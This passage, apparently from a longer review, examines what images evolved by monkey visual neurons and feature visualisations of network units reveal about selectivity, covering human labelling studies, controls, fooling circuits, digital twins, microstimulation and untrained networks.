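where each r is the average firing rate above background. They counted a unit in the central part of IT as a face unit if its index exceeded 0.5, which for positive rates means that faces evoked more than three times the response that objects did. Non-face units had an index below zero. The main analysis used 39 images evolved by face units and 47 by non-face units. The face units responded to their evolved images about as strongly as to photographs of faces.

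People might fail to see a face simply because of the generator's style. To control for this, Bardon and colleagues took ordinary photographs, ten of faces and ten of other things, and searched for the generator codes that best reproduced them. These restyled images have the generator's style but known content.

The study included six experiments with online participants, and each image received at least 25 responses. The instructions never defined a face or mentioned the hypothesis.

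1. Participants described each image in one word. For face-unit images the most common answers were "monkey" (14%), "dog" and "art" (5% each), and "animal" and "face" (4% each). For restyled faces, the top answer was "face" (30%), followed by "man" and "woman".
2. Participants chose the best of five categories, drawn from a list of ten that included faces, dogs, chairs and clouds.
3. Participants saw an evolved image between two photographs and chose the more similar one. For face-unit images they picked dogs 70% of the time and faces 68%, when those were on offer. For non-face-unit images they picked butterflies 66% of the time, dogs 65% and faces 56%.
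4. Participants clicked on the mouth, guessing if necessary. If an image contains a visible face, different people should click in the same place.
5. Participants answered whether there was a face in the image.
6. Participants rated how face-like the image was, from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Face photographs | Restyled faces | Face-unit images | Non-face-unit images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "face" when it was one of five options | 97% | Almost always | 44% | 27% |
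| Scatter of clicks on the mouth (entropy) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Said that a face was present | 94% | 84% | 19% | 11% |
| Rating of how face-like it was | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

People saw a face in 84% of cases when the generator was reproducing one, but in only 19% when a face unit had guided the search, so the generator's style is not the main obstacle to recognising a face. The restyled faces also show that the generator can produce recognisable faces, although a gradient-guided search found the codes for them, and a genetic algorithm might not.

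### What a viewer's answer is worth

These percentages let us calculate likelihood ratios from real data. When "face" was one of the options, the ratio was 0.44 / 0.27, or about 1.6. For the question about whether a face was present, it was 0.19 / 0.11, or about 1.7. Each ratio is the factor by which one viewer's report of a face in one image should multiply the odds that a face unit, rather than a non-face unit, evolved it. Someone who starts at even odds and hears "yes, there is a face" should then put the probability of a face unit at about 63%. A "no" should shift the odds even less, because its ratio is 0.81 / 0.89, or about 0.9.

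Averaging over many viewers helps somewhat. The share of "face" choices varied between images with a standard deviation of about 0.2 in both groups. If the shares are roughly normally distributed, a random face-unit image would have a higher share than a random non-face-unit image about 71% of the time, compared with about 65% for the yes-or-no question. More viewers could not raise these figures much, because most of the spread comes from differences between the images.

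The wording of the question strongly affects how often people see a face. Viewers called images from face units a face 4% of the time when they could use any word, 19% when asked directly, and 44% when "face" was one of five choices. For images from non-face units, the figures were 2%, 11% and 27%, so the ratio stayed between about 1.6 and 2. The 44% therefore means little unless it is compared with the 27%.

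The word "monkey" best separated the two groups, with people using it for 14% of face-unit images and 3% of the others. That makes it a more promising label than "face". But it was picked from many possible words after the answers came in, so it needs to be confirmed on a new set of images.

### Units that follow features and not the category

Bardon and colleagues conclude that face units respond to visual features that tend to occur in faces rather than to faces as a category. If a unit represented the category, the images that excite it as much as real faces do should look like faces to a viewer, but most of them don't.

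Evolved images are stronger evidence for refuting a claim about a unit than for naming its preferred feature, because the refutation doesn't depend on where the details came from. Suppose the generator supplied everything in the picture except one dark curve. The picture is still not a face, and the unit still responds to it as it does to a face, so the unit doesn't respond only to faces.

The units do have some connection with faces. Participants also rated 131 natural images that some of the monkeys had seen. For face units, the average correlation between rating and firing rate was 0.44. The correlation tended to be higher in units that were more face-selective, even when the analysis included only pictures of non-face objects. The evolved images didn't fit this pattern, because they had low ratings but produced some of the highest firing rates.

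The main caveat is that humans judged images made by monkey neurons. A monkey might see a face where people see a smear, and Bardon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. More specifically, the images might show monkey faces, which people hesitate to call faces. The ratings count against that, since people gave photographs of monkey faces at least 3 and the face-unit images an average of 1.6.

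Participants also judged the whole frame, including content that the unit never influenced, and that content could have hidden a face. Cropping each image to the part that affects the unit would test this. The units could also help the animal detect faces even if each one responds only to features. Bardon and colleagues point out that testing this would require interfering with the units' activity.

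### How to test a name

Blind labelling, as in these six experiments, removes the effect of knowing what the unit prefers. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied it to artificial units in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs?*, using a generator to make 100 images for each of a set of AlexNet units and asking people to interpret them. Under 5% of the units in the hidden layers had images that people could interpret consistently. A figure with a few striking examples can easily give the impression that such units are common.

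Blinded viewers can still agree on a name that is wrong for the unit, because they may all notice the most obvious object in the picture. One remedy is to have one group describe the final image from a run and a second group use that description to find an image from a different run on the same site, among images from other sites. If the description mentions only details the generator happened to add in the first run, the second group will do no better than chance.

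A proposed name must also be compared with alternatives. If "face" is the only option that describes something round with dark spots, people will choose it because nothing else fits better. The list in the five-way experiment had neither "monkey" nor a shape such as "pale oval with two dark dots". The most useful alternatives are slightly broader or narrower than the proposed name. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether the usual methods of scoring a description can distinguish the correct concept from such alternatives. In its "extra labels" test, the alternative covers everything the correct concept covers, plus as much again. If the correct answer is "dog faces", the alternative might be "animal faces". Most of the scoring methods failed either this test or the opposite one, in which the alternative leaves out part of the concept. A high score for "face" is therefore poor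 evidence unless the same method gives "round thing with dark spots" a lower score.

Removing the named part tests whether the unit's response depends on it. For a picture like Ri-17's, the experimenters could cover the two dark circles with the surrounding pink and show the monkey the original and edited versions. They would also need a version with an equally large change somewhere else, because any edit might reduce the response. If only the loss of the circles lowers the firing rate, the response depends on something in that place. Moving the circles apart or turning the picture upside down would show whether the arrangement matters, as it should if the unit responds to faces.

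The opposite test, showing the part on its own, is harder to interpret. Ponce and colleagues cite earlier work on neurons that are sensitive to the size of the eyes in a face but respond weakly to eyes alone. So a weak response to two isolated circles would not show that the circles are irrelevant.

### Turning a description back into images

The most demanding test is to have someone draw new images from the description without seeing the original picture. If the description captures what the unit responds to, the new images should excite it too. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, automated this test for 205 neurons in V4 and 438 in V1, using digital twins in place of the neurons.

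For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and kept the 15 with the highest predicted responses. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that handles both images and text, wrote a detailed caption for each photograph and then condensed the 15 captions into one paragraph about the neuron. They instructed Gemini to use visual terms instead of categories, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" instead of "an eye". Gemini then wrote 15 prompts from the paragraph, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 drew them. A program rotated, shifted and resized each drawing to find the version with the highest predicted response.

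In V4, the response to the best image exceeded the 95th percentile of responses to ImageNet photographs for 96.1% of neurons, and the 99th percentile for 84.4%. In V1, the figures were 96.1% and 80.6%. As a control, Lad and colleagues applied the same rotations, shifts and changes of size to random photographs. Responses to these exceeded the 95th percentile for only 8.8% of V4 neurons and the 99th for none.

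That control looks too easy to beat. A random photograph has a 5% chance of passing the 95th percentile by definition, so the best of 15 would pass for 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%, of neurons even without rotations. The 8.8% figure means that the control did not select the best of 15 in the same way. With that selection, random photographs would pass the 99th percentile for at least 14% of V4 neurons, and rotations would raise this by an unknown amount. The 84.4% result probably still beats the proper baseline, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

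A fairer control would use images made from another neuron's description, with the same number of attempts. This would also test whether the words are specific to the neuron. Lad and colleagues have some evidence that they are. They measured how similar each pair of neurons was, first from the predicted population responses to the neurons' top photographs, then from the predicted responses to images made from the descriptions. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1, far above the correlations with shuffled labels. The descriptions therefore preserve some of what distinguishes one neuron from another, and more of it in V4 than in V1.

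They treat V1 as a check on the method, since the descriptions correctly mention oriented edges, which neuroscientists already know V1 neurons prefer. But the program could rotate every drawing through a full circle before scoring it, so a description that named the wrong orientation would have scored just as well. The images can therefore be used to test whether a description is right to mention edges, but not whether it gives the right angle.

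The monkeys were not shown any of the new images. The twins predict responses to photographs reasonably well for the neurons in the study, but in V4 the study included only the 52% of recorded neurons that were predicted best. Lad and colleagues also warn that the models they used for captions, drawings and the V4 twin all learned from data that overlap heavily with ImageNet, which also supplied the photographs. All of these models handle features that are common in ImageNet easily, so their outputs may match each other more closely than any of them matches the neuron's responses. Showing the images to the animals would resolve much of this uncertainty.

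### Whether a more readable image is a more faithful one

Many attempts to improve feature visualisation aim for pictures that people can recognise. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, have one of the most successful methods for artificial units. They do not maximise the unit's activation. They start with about 50 reference photographs and adjust an image until its features, as the network computes them, are distributed like those of the photographs. For one channel of a layer, the quantity to minimise is

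(1/n) Σ (a_i − r_i)²,

where a_i is the i-th largest of the n activations that the image produces in that channel, and r_i is the average i-th largest across the references. An image with the same striking pattern repeated everywhere would have too many high activations, so the method discourages it.

VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise than those from MACO, a leading earlier method. For a standard network, ResNet-50, the image-and-text model CLIP identified the intended category in 67% of VITAL pictures, 13% of MACO pictures and 69% of real photographs. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the VITAL pictures to the right category, compared with 29% for MACO, so a picture is not more faithful just because it is harder to read. In a study with 58 people, those asked to name a picture without hints also came much closer to the right answer with VITAL.

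For a unit that stands for a category, however, the references are random photographs from that category. Someone who correctly names the picture for the "espresso" unit has mostly recovered the label that Görgün and colleagues used to choose the photographs. Their criticism of generators, that nobody can tell which parts of a picture come from the network, also applies to reference photographs.

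One of their own experiments shows how much the references contribute to making the pictures recognisable. When they mixed 5, 10 and then 20 photographs from other categories into the reference set, the share of pictures that CLIP recognised fell from 67% to 61%, 56% and 47%. The unit had not changed, and ResNet-50, the network it belongs to, still put over 99% of the pictures in the intended category.

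For units inside the network, the references are the image patches that activate the unit most, so the unit does influence the choice of references. But the resulting picture, unlike an evolved image, resembles those patches by construction, so it is not a second source of evidence alongside them.

Görgün and colleagues also describe a trade-off between what people can interpret and what the model does. Their picture for "agaric" shows a whole mushroom, but when they weight each feature by how much it contributes to the unit's response, the picture shows only the cap and the colour of the spores, which seem to be what the network uses. Some units also respond to unrelated things, such as burritos and the bodies of dogs, and a single clear picture of a burrito would misrepresent such a unit.

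In the most relevant test, 42 people used the pictures to predict how changes to an image, such as covering part of it, would affect a unit. For units inside the network, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with an older method. The gain is modest, but it is in predicting the unit's behaviour, not just in recognising an object. Experimenters could run the same test on a monkey neuron by showing people its evolved image, asking which of two edits to an image would lower the firing rate more, and then showing both edited versions to the monkey.

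## Whether the strongest image shows what the unit does on ordinary images

Suppose a unit's evolved image shows two dark spots on a pink background, and further tests confirm that both the spots and the pink make the unit fire. The fourth premise is that whatever makes the unit respond most strongly also determines how it responds to ordinary images. This premise can be false even for a very simple unit.

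Let s measure how clearly an image shows two dark spots and p how pink it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Unit A fires at 90s + 10p spikes per second, and unit B at 10s + 90p.

| Image | s | p | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink face with dark eyes | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Grey face with dark eyes | 1 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Plain pink plate | 0 | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Grey wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

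A perfect search for the strongest response would return the same image for both units, with the same firing rate. A search for the weakest response wouldn't distinguish them either. But if these four kinds of image were equally common, the two units' responses would correlate at only 0.22, because unit A responds mostly to the spots and unit B mostly to the colour.

### Photographs near the evolved image

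The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from a test by Ponce and colleagues. They ran three or four evolution experiments on a single IT unit in each of three monkeys. After each run, they used their fc6 matching to rank tens of thousands of photographs by similarity to the best final image. In the same session, they then showed the unit the ten nearest photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten farthest, along with the 40 images of the last generation.

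The evolved images evoked the most firing, followed by the near photographs, and the middle and far photographs evoked the least. Ponce and colleagues fitted a line through the three groups of photographs. Its median slope ranged from −5.7 to −21.1 spikes per second per step, depending on the monkey. The slope of a line through three equal, evenly spaced groups is half the difference between the two end groups, so the near photographs evoked roughly 11 to 42 more spikes per second than the far ones.

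These responses are new data, because Ponce and colleagues chose the photographs by their distance from the evolved image, without using the neuron's responses to them, and recorded the spikes afterwards. The distance measure and the generator both rely on AlexNet's fc6 layer. But neither AlexNet nor the generator contains any information about this neuron, so sharing that layer cannot by itself make the neuron fire more to photographs closer to the evolved image.

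However, if the generator is biased so that most of what it draws lies closer to animals than to buildings in fc6, almost any evolved image will have animals among its neighbours, and almost any site in an area that prefers animals will pass the test. The bias cannot be overwhelming, since the images from monkey Y1 matched espresso makers and whiskey jugs. Still, the size of the slope means little until someone compares it with the slopes from rival predictors.

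The experimenters could test whether the evolved image predicts the unit's responses to new photographs better than its tuning to natural images does. They could average the fc6 numbers of the ten photographs that excited the unit most in an earlier session, then rank the new photographs by their distance from that average. If this predicts the responses equally well, the evolved image adds nothing to what the experimenters could learn from the earlier photographs. They could also use the evolved image of a different unit in the same area. If it predicts the responses just as well, the slope reflects a preference shared across the area rather than one specific to this unit. A third comparison could use the final image of a null run.

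Even if a unit's own evolved image did best in all these comparisons, we might not know which of the image's features matter to the unit. Units A and B would both pass the test, because the nearest photographs would be pink with dark spots and the farthest would have neither feature. Photographs with only one of these features would help show which ones matter. A few hundred photographs chosen at random would include some such photographs and would also show how well distance predicts responses at all distances, rather than mainly at the extremes.

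In another experiment, Ponce and colleagues measured one neuron's responses to about 2,500 natural images and 244 evolved ones, showing each at least ten times. They fitted a linear model to the responses to natural images, using fc6 numbers as predictors. The model predicted responses to other natural images reasonably well but underestimated responses to the evolved images. A second neuron gave the same result. The evolved images may contain features that photographs lack, or the same features may matter in both, with the firing rate climbing more steeply near the top than a linear model allows. The second explanation is compatible with the fourth premise, but the first would cast doubt on it.

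### Changes of position, size and rotation

A neuron's selectivity also includes its tolerance to changes in an image. IT neurons tend to keep their preferences when an object moves, changes size or rotates, and Ponce and colleagues tested whether this also holds for evolved images. They showed two monkeys three natural and three evolved images at three positions, three sizes and four rotations, and measured tolerance by how well the neuron's ranking of the images was preserved across these changes.

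The ranking held up better for natural images than for evolved ones. Ponce and colleagues suggest that a neuron's tolerance depends on how strongly the test images activate it. If so, an experimenter who studied a neuron only with its evolved image would underestimate its tolerance to changes in ordinary objects.

The choice of images could also explain the result. The natural images were a near, a middle and a far match to the evolved image, so the neuron should respond to them very differently. The evolved images all came from the final generation and probably excited the neuron about equally. Noise can easily reverse the order of nearly equal responses, and with three images a single swap between neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.5. The experimenters could test this by choosing natural and evolved images so that the neuron's responses are spread equally widely within each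 set.

### Units built to mislead

In artificial networks, researchers can change a unit's strongest image without changing its responses to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Don't trust your eyes* with what they call a fooling circuit. Starting with Inception-V1, a standard image classifier, they built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a donut.

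The circuit relies on a small added classifier, which outputs n = 1 for a photograph and n = 0 for the synthetic images that arise during feature visualisation. With a very large constant k, the new unit's response is

max(0, donut − k·n) + max(0, feather − k·(1 − n)),

where "donut" and "feather" are the activations of two existing units. For a photograph, the first term is zero and the unit copies the feather unit. During feature visualisation the second term is zero, so the search climbs towards a donut. Geirhos and colleagues fitted such circuits to the whole last layer and shuffled all its visualisations, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could even make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

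Their second method, which uses no classifier, added units to another network, ResNet-50. These units stay inactive for every natural image and switch on only when the activation goes beyond the natural range, as it usually does during feature visualisation. Feature visualisation then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Nobody has tampered with a monkey's neurons in this way, so the circuits show what is possible but not how common it is. The silent units are the more relevant of the two for neuroscience, because they depend on the gap between the strongest response to a photograph and the strongest response to any image. Evolved images drew stronger responses than the reference images in about half of the experiments on IT. In those experiments, the evolved images produced firing in a range where the experimenters had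 no photographs for comparison.

### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing the images that excite a unit most and least, and the response to each, guarantees little about its response to a new image. Always guessing the midpoint of the two known responses gives an error of at most half the range between them. No method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, either for units in general or for units in trained networks. Nor can any method guarantee to tell whether the new response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

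This holds even for a unit that just computes a weighted sum of two or more inputs, as units A and B do. The grey face is near the top of the range for one and near the bottom for the other. Likewise, the best patch for a first-layer unit of CaffeNet shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

A method can fail in the worst case and still predict well for most units and most photographs, so the theorems don't rule out that evolved images are informative. But they do show that the information has to come from extra knowledge about the unit. For example, if a unit's responses to any two images differ by at most L times the distance between them, then every image within distance r of the best one evokes a response within L·r of the maximum. Geirhos and colleagues show that if L is small enough, the best and worst images reveal whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum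 or the minimum.

The test with near and far photographs partly tests this kind of smoothness, but in fc6 instead of pixels. Even the nearest photographs are not very close to the evolved image. Across all the evolution experiments, the fc6 numbers of the hundred best matches had a median correlation of only 0.36 with those of the evolved image. Wang and Ponce found bell-shaped tuning around many evolved images, but they measured it along directions in a generator's code, not among photographs.

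### How ordinary networks process the images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in networks that nobody has manipulated. They made visualisations for last-layer units of the normal Inception-V1, where each unit stands for a known category. They then passed the visualisations through the network and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs. If the "cat" visualisation shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do.

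The similarity scale runs from 0, the similarity between photographs of different categories, to 1, the similarity between photographs of the same category. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, so the network processed a picture made for "cat" about as differently from a cat photograph as it would a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

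Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. That is a little strong, because a line drawing of a cat might also be processed differently from a photograph in the early layers, where units respond to fine texture, and still show what matters about cats. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but the mismatch extended into layers whose units respond to parts of objects, which is a more serious problem. They recommend using the visualisations for exploration, not for confirming a hypothesis.

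The Inception-V1 visualisations came from direct optimisation without a trained generator, so images evolved through DeePSim might better show what a unit does on ordinary images. Neurons may also be harder to fool than artificial units, since researchers have found that images doctored to fool artificial networks barely affect monkey neurons. The theorems apply to neurons too, but the Inception-V1 result can't be assumed to hold for them without a test.

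The same test could be run in visual cortex. Experimenters could evolve an image for a site in IT while recording from an array in V4, an earlier area. They would then compare the V4 activity pattern for the evolved image with the patterns for photographs the IT site prefers and for photographs it doesn't. If the evolved image's V4 pattern were unlike that of any preferred photograph, the image would probably be exciting the site by a different route than those photographs do.

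### What people can predict from the pictures

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict what the unit will do. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on units of Inception-V1. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. In one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

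The experiment had five groups of 50 online participants. Before choosing, participants in four of the groups saw nine reference images. One group saw visualisations, one saw photographs that activate the unit, one saw a mixture of the two, and one saw photographs blurred except for one important patch. The fifth group saw no references.

People were right 67% of the time with visualisations (68% in the paper's abstract), 66% to 67% with the other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. If people either know the answer or guess, they knew it in about 34% of trials with visualisations and 20% without references. Simple rules that ignore the unit, such as always choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible, reached 63%. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants.

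The visualisations helped, but no more than photographs did. Accuracy varied a lot between units and was higher when the two squares had very different effects. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the choice of trials, which may be why participants in the later VITAL study scored 87% or more on a similar task, even with older kinds of picture. Comparing kinds of reference within one study is more reliable than relying on any single percentage.

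Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), ran a larger study on 767 units in nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then judged which of two new photographs would activate it more. Two of the networks were vision transformers, a newer design with no generally accepted visualisation method, so the researchers tested those with photographs only. In the other seven networks, visualisations helped participants less than photographs did. The newer networks were no easier to interpret than Inception-V1.

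In the standard task, the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range, and people who had seen example photographs were right about 80% of the time. In a variation that bears directly on the fourth premise, the researchers used photographs with less extreme activations, and accuracy dropped sharply. People could learn which images fall at the ends of a unit's range without learning much about the middle, where most ordinary images fall.

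These results come from people interpreting pictures of artificial units, and nobody has run the same experiment with evolved images and monkey neurons. There is no obvious reason to expect neurons to be easier to interpret, especially since face units in IT responded more strongly to photographs that looked more like faces, but their evolved images seldom looked like faces.

### Neurons with a preferred and a suppressing feature

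A search for the maximum also misses the features that lower a neuron's firing rate. Researchers recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 of macaques and built digital twins, which are models that predict each neuron's response to an image. They kept the twins that predicted well (443 for V1 and 205 for V4), ran 1.2 million photographs through each, and examined the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses.

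Many of the neurons fired steadily even when the monkey looked at a grey screen, so an image could push the rate below this baseline as well as above it. In these neurons, the photographs that drew the weakest responses resembled one another about as much as those that drew the strongest, for example by sharing a texture or a type of contour. By a cutoff that the researchers admit is arbitrary, 168 of the 205 V4 neurons had graded responses of this kind. The others were more like the classical detector, which stays quiet until its feature appears.

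Recordings from the monkeys also support the finding. The monkeys saw 75 test photographs repeatedly, and the one that a twin ranked lowest typically evoked firing below baseline in the graded neurons. In the other neurons, the twins could not identify the weakest photograph because most photographs evoked almost no response.

The researchers then tested how well a V4 neuron's best and worst images predict its twin's responses to other images. They scored about 200,000 computer-rendered scenes by their similarity to each of the two images, and used the two scores to predict the responses. The scores explained 23% of the variance on average for the graded neurons and 13% for the others. When random images replaced the best and worst images, these figures fell to 4% and 2%. For the graded neurons, replacing only the worst image also made the predictions significantly worse, so the best image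 alone leaves out something that affects ordinary responses.

Knowing both extremes still left more than three quarters of the variance unexplained. Some of that may be due to the linear fit and to the similarity measure, which was designed to match human judgements. The share explained is well above zero, and it is probably the most direct estimate available of how far the fourth premise holds for real neurons.

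The researchers found no consistent relation between a neuron's preferred feature and the feature that suppresses it, so experimenters have to look for the suppressing feature separately. They could run an evolution that keeps the codes with the lowest scores, if the neuron's baseline firing rate is high enough for a drop to be noticeable. This search would also be worth trying in IT, where other studies have reported suppression by non-preferred images.

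### Stimulating the neurons

Experimenters can also make neurons fire and observe what the animal reports. In one experiment, small currents applied to clusters of IT neurons that preferred faces made monkeys more likely to choose "face" over "object". *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a 2015 review, describes the same pattern for several visual properties, with choices shifting towards whatever the stimulated neurons represent.

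The review also considers whether the animals simply notice the stimulation and respond differently on those trials. Human patients report flashes of light when surgeons stimulate their visual cortex. But a flash alone would not explain why stimulating face-preferring sites in particular shifts choices towards faces, unless the rewards had taught the animal to respond that way.

Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, combined stimulation with an image generator, using a method from Papale and colleagues (2024). The experimenters record IT activity while a monkey views 4,000 random images from the generator, then use a linear mapping to link the activity to the generator's code. In this mapping, they raise or lower one site's activity by up to five standard deviations while holding the other sites fixed, and use the generator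 to turn the results into a series of seven images.

The mapping uses weak and moderate responses as well as strong ones, so, unlike an evolution run, the series shows how images change as the site's activity rises, not only which images produce the strongest response. This difference matters for the fourth premise. However, the 4,000 images came from the generator, so the series may not describe the site's responses to real photographs.

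Two monkeys matched images to one end of a series or the other, with and without electrical stimulation at the site. Mehrer and colleagues had chosen the sites and series using an artificial network that simulates the effects of stimulation. The network's predicted shifts in the monkeys' choices correlated with the actual shifts at 0.53, but tended to be too large. In a second experiment, stimulation shifted one monkey's choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043). The other monkey could not take part because its recordings had deteriorated. The second result needs repeating because it comes from one animal and its p-value is so close to the usual threshold.

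In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024) used a monkey's behaviour, instead of its neurons' spikes, to evolve images. They made a patch of IT about 5 by 5 millimetres sensitive to light and implanted small LEDs over it, each of which could activate about a cubic millimetre of cortex. Two monkeys learned to report whether an LED had switched on while they looked at a picture. The picture also changed briefly in every trial, whether or not the LED was on.

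A search algorithm favoured the changes that made the monkeys report stimulation when there had been none, and BigGAN generated new variations of them. Unselected changes caused these false alarms in about 3% to 6% of trials. The search continued until a family of related images caused false alarms at least 60% of the time. Shahbazi and colleagues call the best image in such a family a perceptogram, and take it to resemble what the animal sees during stimulation.

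The perceptogram experiments had better controls than most evolution experiments. When the researchers reassigned the false alarms to images at random, the best families reached significantly lower false-alarm rates than they had with the real data. The researchers also repeated the procedure for one location in each monkey, after gaps of 24 and 10 days, and the second search moved towards an image similar to the one from the first search. These checks make it unlikely that the perceptograms were due to chance, though BigGAN's prior still limits what they can show.

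The LED arrays cannot record spikes, so nobody knows which images the stimulated neurons preferred. A perceptogram therefore cannot confirm or refute any neuron's evolved image. The effect of stimulation also depended strongly on the picture the monkey was looking at, which is a reason to doubt that each patch of cortex corresponds to a single picture.

These experiments support the claim that activity at a site in IT affects what the animal sees, or at least what it reports seeing. This claim about perception is separate from all four claims that people draw from evolved images. The experiments give some support to the selectivity claim when the animal's choices shift towards features that the site is known to prefer in photographs, as with the face clusters. They are not evidence about whether the site acquired that preference through experience.

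*Behavioral detectability of electrical stimulation of inferior temporal neurons* (Azadi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that monkeys detect stimulation of IT neurons more easily while looking at images that those neurons prefer. The next step would be to use electrodes that can both record and stimulate to evolve an image and a perceptogram for the same site. If people who knew nothing about the sites could match the evolved images to the perceptograms, the feature that excites a site most would also resemble what its activity adds to perception.

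## Whether the feature was learned

A neuron can respond to faces without having learned to. An animal may be born with wiring that makes the neuron respond strongly to two dark spots above a third. In an artificial network, the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) might produce the same response even with random weights. An animal that had never seen a face might also develop this response from general experience with edges, curves and shading.

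Write S for how strongly a unit prefers a feature F to other things. The effect of learning from F is then

L = S(with experience of F) − S(without experience of F),

with everything else the same. An evolved image from an adult monkey can provide evidence about the first term, because the monkey has had the experience. It provides none about the second. If one neuron preferred faces from birth and another acquired the same preference over a year, their responses could lead to the same picture. A better search or generator would not help, because the missing term concerns an animal with a different history. In artificial networks, researchers can control that history.

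### Changing what a network is trained on

Nguyen and colleagues used doctored photographs to test the generator's prior, and these photographs also test whether the units learned their features. Within each network, the units for ordinary and doctored categories shared the same architecture, earlier layers and generator, and differed only in the photographs they had to recognise. The difference between the images evolved for the two kinds of unit must therefore come from training.

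The evidence consists of example pictures and a description of what they often show, without a count or blind judges. It also covers only output units, which are trained to respond to assigned categories. Units in the middle of a network and neurons in IT have no assigned category, so nobody knows in advance what their pictures should look like.

Nguyen and colleagues also saved a copy of CaffeNet every 10,000 training steps and made pictures for the same units in each copy. The pictures began blurry and became clearer over the first 200,000 steps, roughly in line with the network's accuracy on new photographs. Pictures for the "swimming trunks" unit at first showed people against a blue ocean, and by about 300,000 steps they showed the clothing itself. Since the generator never changed, a consistent shift like this is good evidence of learning.

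However, a unit can produce a recognisable picture without having learned its category well. Two other networks, trained on only 10% and 25% of ImageNet, classified their own training photographs perfectly but got only 20.2% and 31.5% of new ones right, compared with 57.4% for the standard network. The pictures generated for their units were worse than the standard network's but still recognisable.

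### Face-like pictures from untrained networks

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek and colleagues gave an untrained AlexNet random weights in its convolutional layers and showed it grey images of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, 200 of each. They called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other kind of image (p < 0.001). In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units were face-selective. If the kind of image made no difference to any unit, at most about 22 would be expected to qualify by chance, because only half of the false positives in a two-sided test would be in favour of faces.

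The preference held for four new sets of faces, so it did not result from choosing and testing units on the same photographs. It did not extend to scrambled faces, which suggests that the units responded to the arrangement of a face and not only to its parts.

The team then ran XDREAM on these units, using a generator trained on ImageNet. After 100 generations, the pictures looked face-like and excited the units more than photographs of faces did. The generator could be responsible for the resemblance, since ImageNet contains many faces. But the face-selective units also produced face-like pictures when the team used the method that adds up random blurred spots, which needs no generator. With both methods, pictures from these units correlated better, pixel by pixel, with photographs of faces than did pictures from units that preferred other objects. This score doesn't depend on a viewer's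 judgement, but a picture with only the light and dark areas of an average face would also score well.

The procedure produced face-like pictures for these units even though they had learned nothing, so a face-like picture alone cannot show that a unit learned to respond to faces.

Baek and colleagues compared ten untrained networks with ten trained on ImageNet, and analysed 4,267 face-selective units from the untrained networks and 3,561 from the trained ones. Finding a face-selective unit was thus slightly less likely in a trained network, with a likelihood ratio of 3,561 / 4,267, or about 0.83. A face-like picture therefore doesn't favour learning, even though only 0.6% of the untrained units were face-selective. Neuroscientists also often record from areas that they already know prefer faces, so the rarity of face-selective units elsewhere matters little.

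Training did change how strong the preference was, which comparing networks can reveal but no single picture could. Baek and colleagues trained networks on three image sets: ImageNet, 500 ImageNet categories without recognisable faces, and ImageNet with an added face category. Compared with untrained networks, face selectivity rose after training with the added category and fell after training on either of the other sets, including ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no category for them. The generator-free pictures showed a clear face after training with the added category and a disrupted one after training without faces.

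How strongly an evolved image suggests learning also depends on what it shows. The team found untrained units selective for only 39 of ImageNet's thousand categories. Objects whose images formed tight clusters in the network's responses tended to have more such units, which the team attributes to the objects' simple shapes. A face is therefore one of the less informative things to find. A tested preference for one of the other 961 categories would be better evidence of training.

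Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained AlexNet after removing every image that contained a face. Face-selective groups of units still emerged, though they were less specialised than usual. These units might have learned their preference from other objects or had it before training.

An AlexNet with random weights differs from a newborn monkey's brain in that it applies the same filters at every position in the image. Baek and colleagues caution that unlearned selectivity may not be the kind adult animals have. Their result shows only that a layered network can produce face selectivity without learning, and an image evolved by a monkey neuron does not rule out that the neuron's selectivity arose this way.

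### Random networks as a routine control

*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) concludes that if an untrained network supports the same visualisation, the visualisation gives information about the architecture, not the training.

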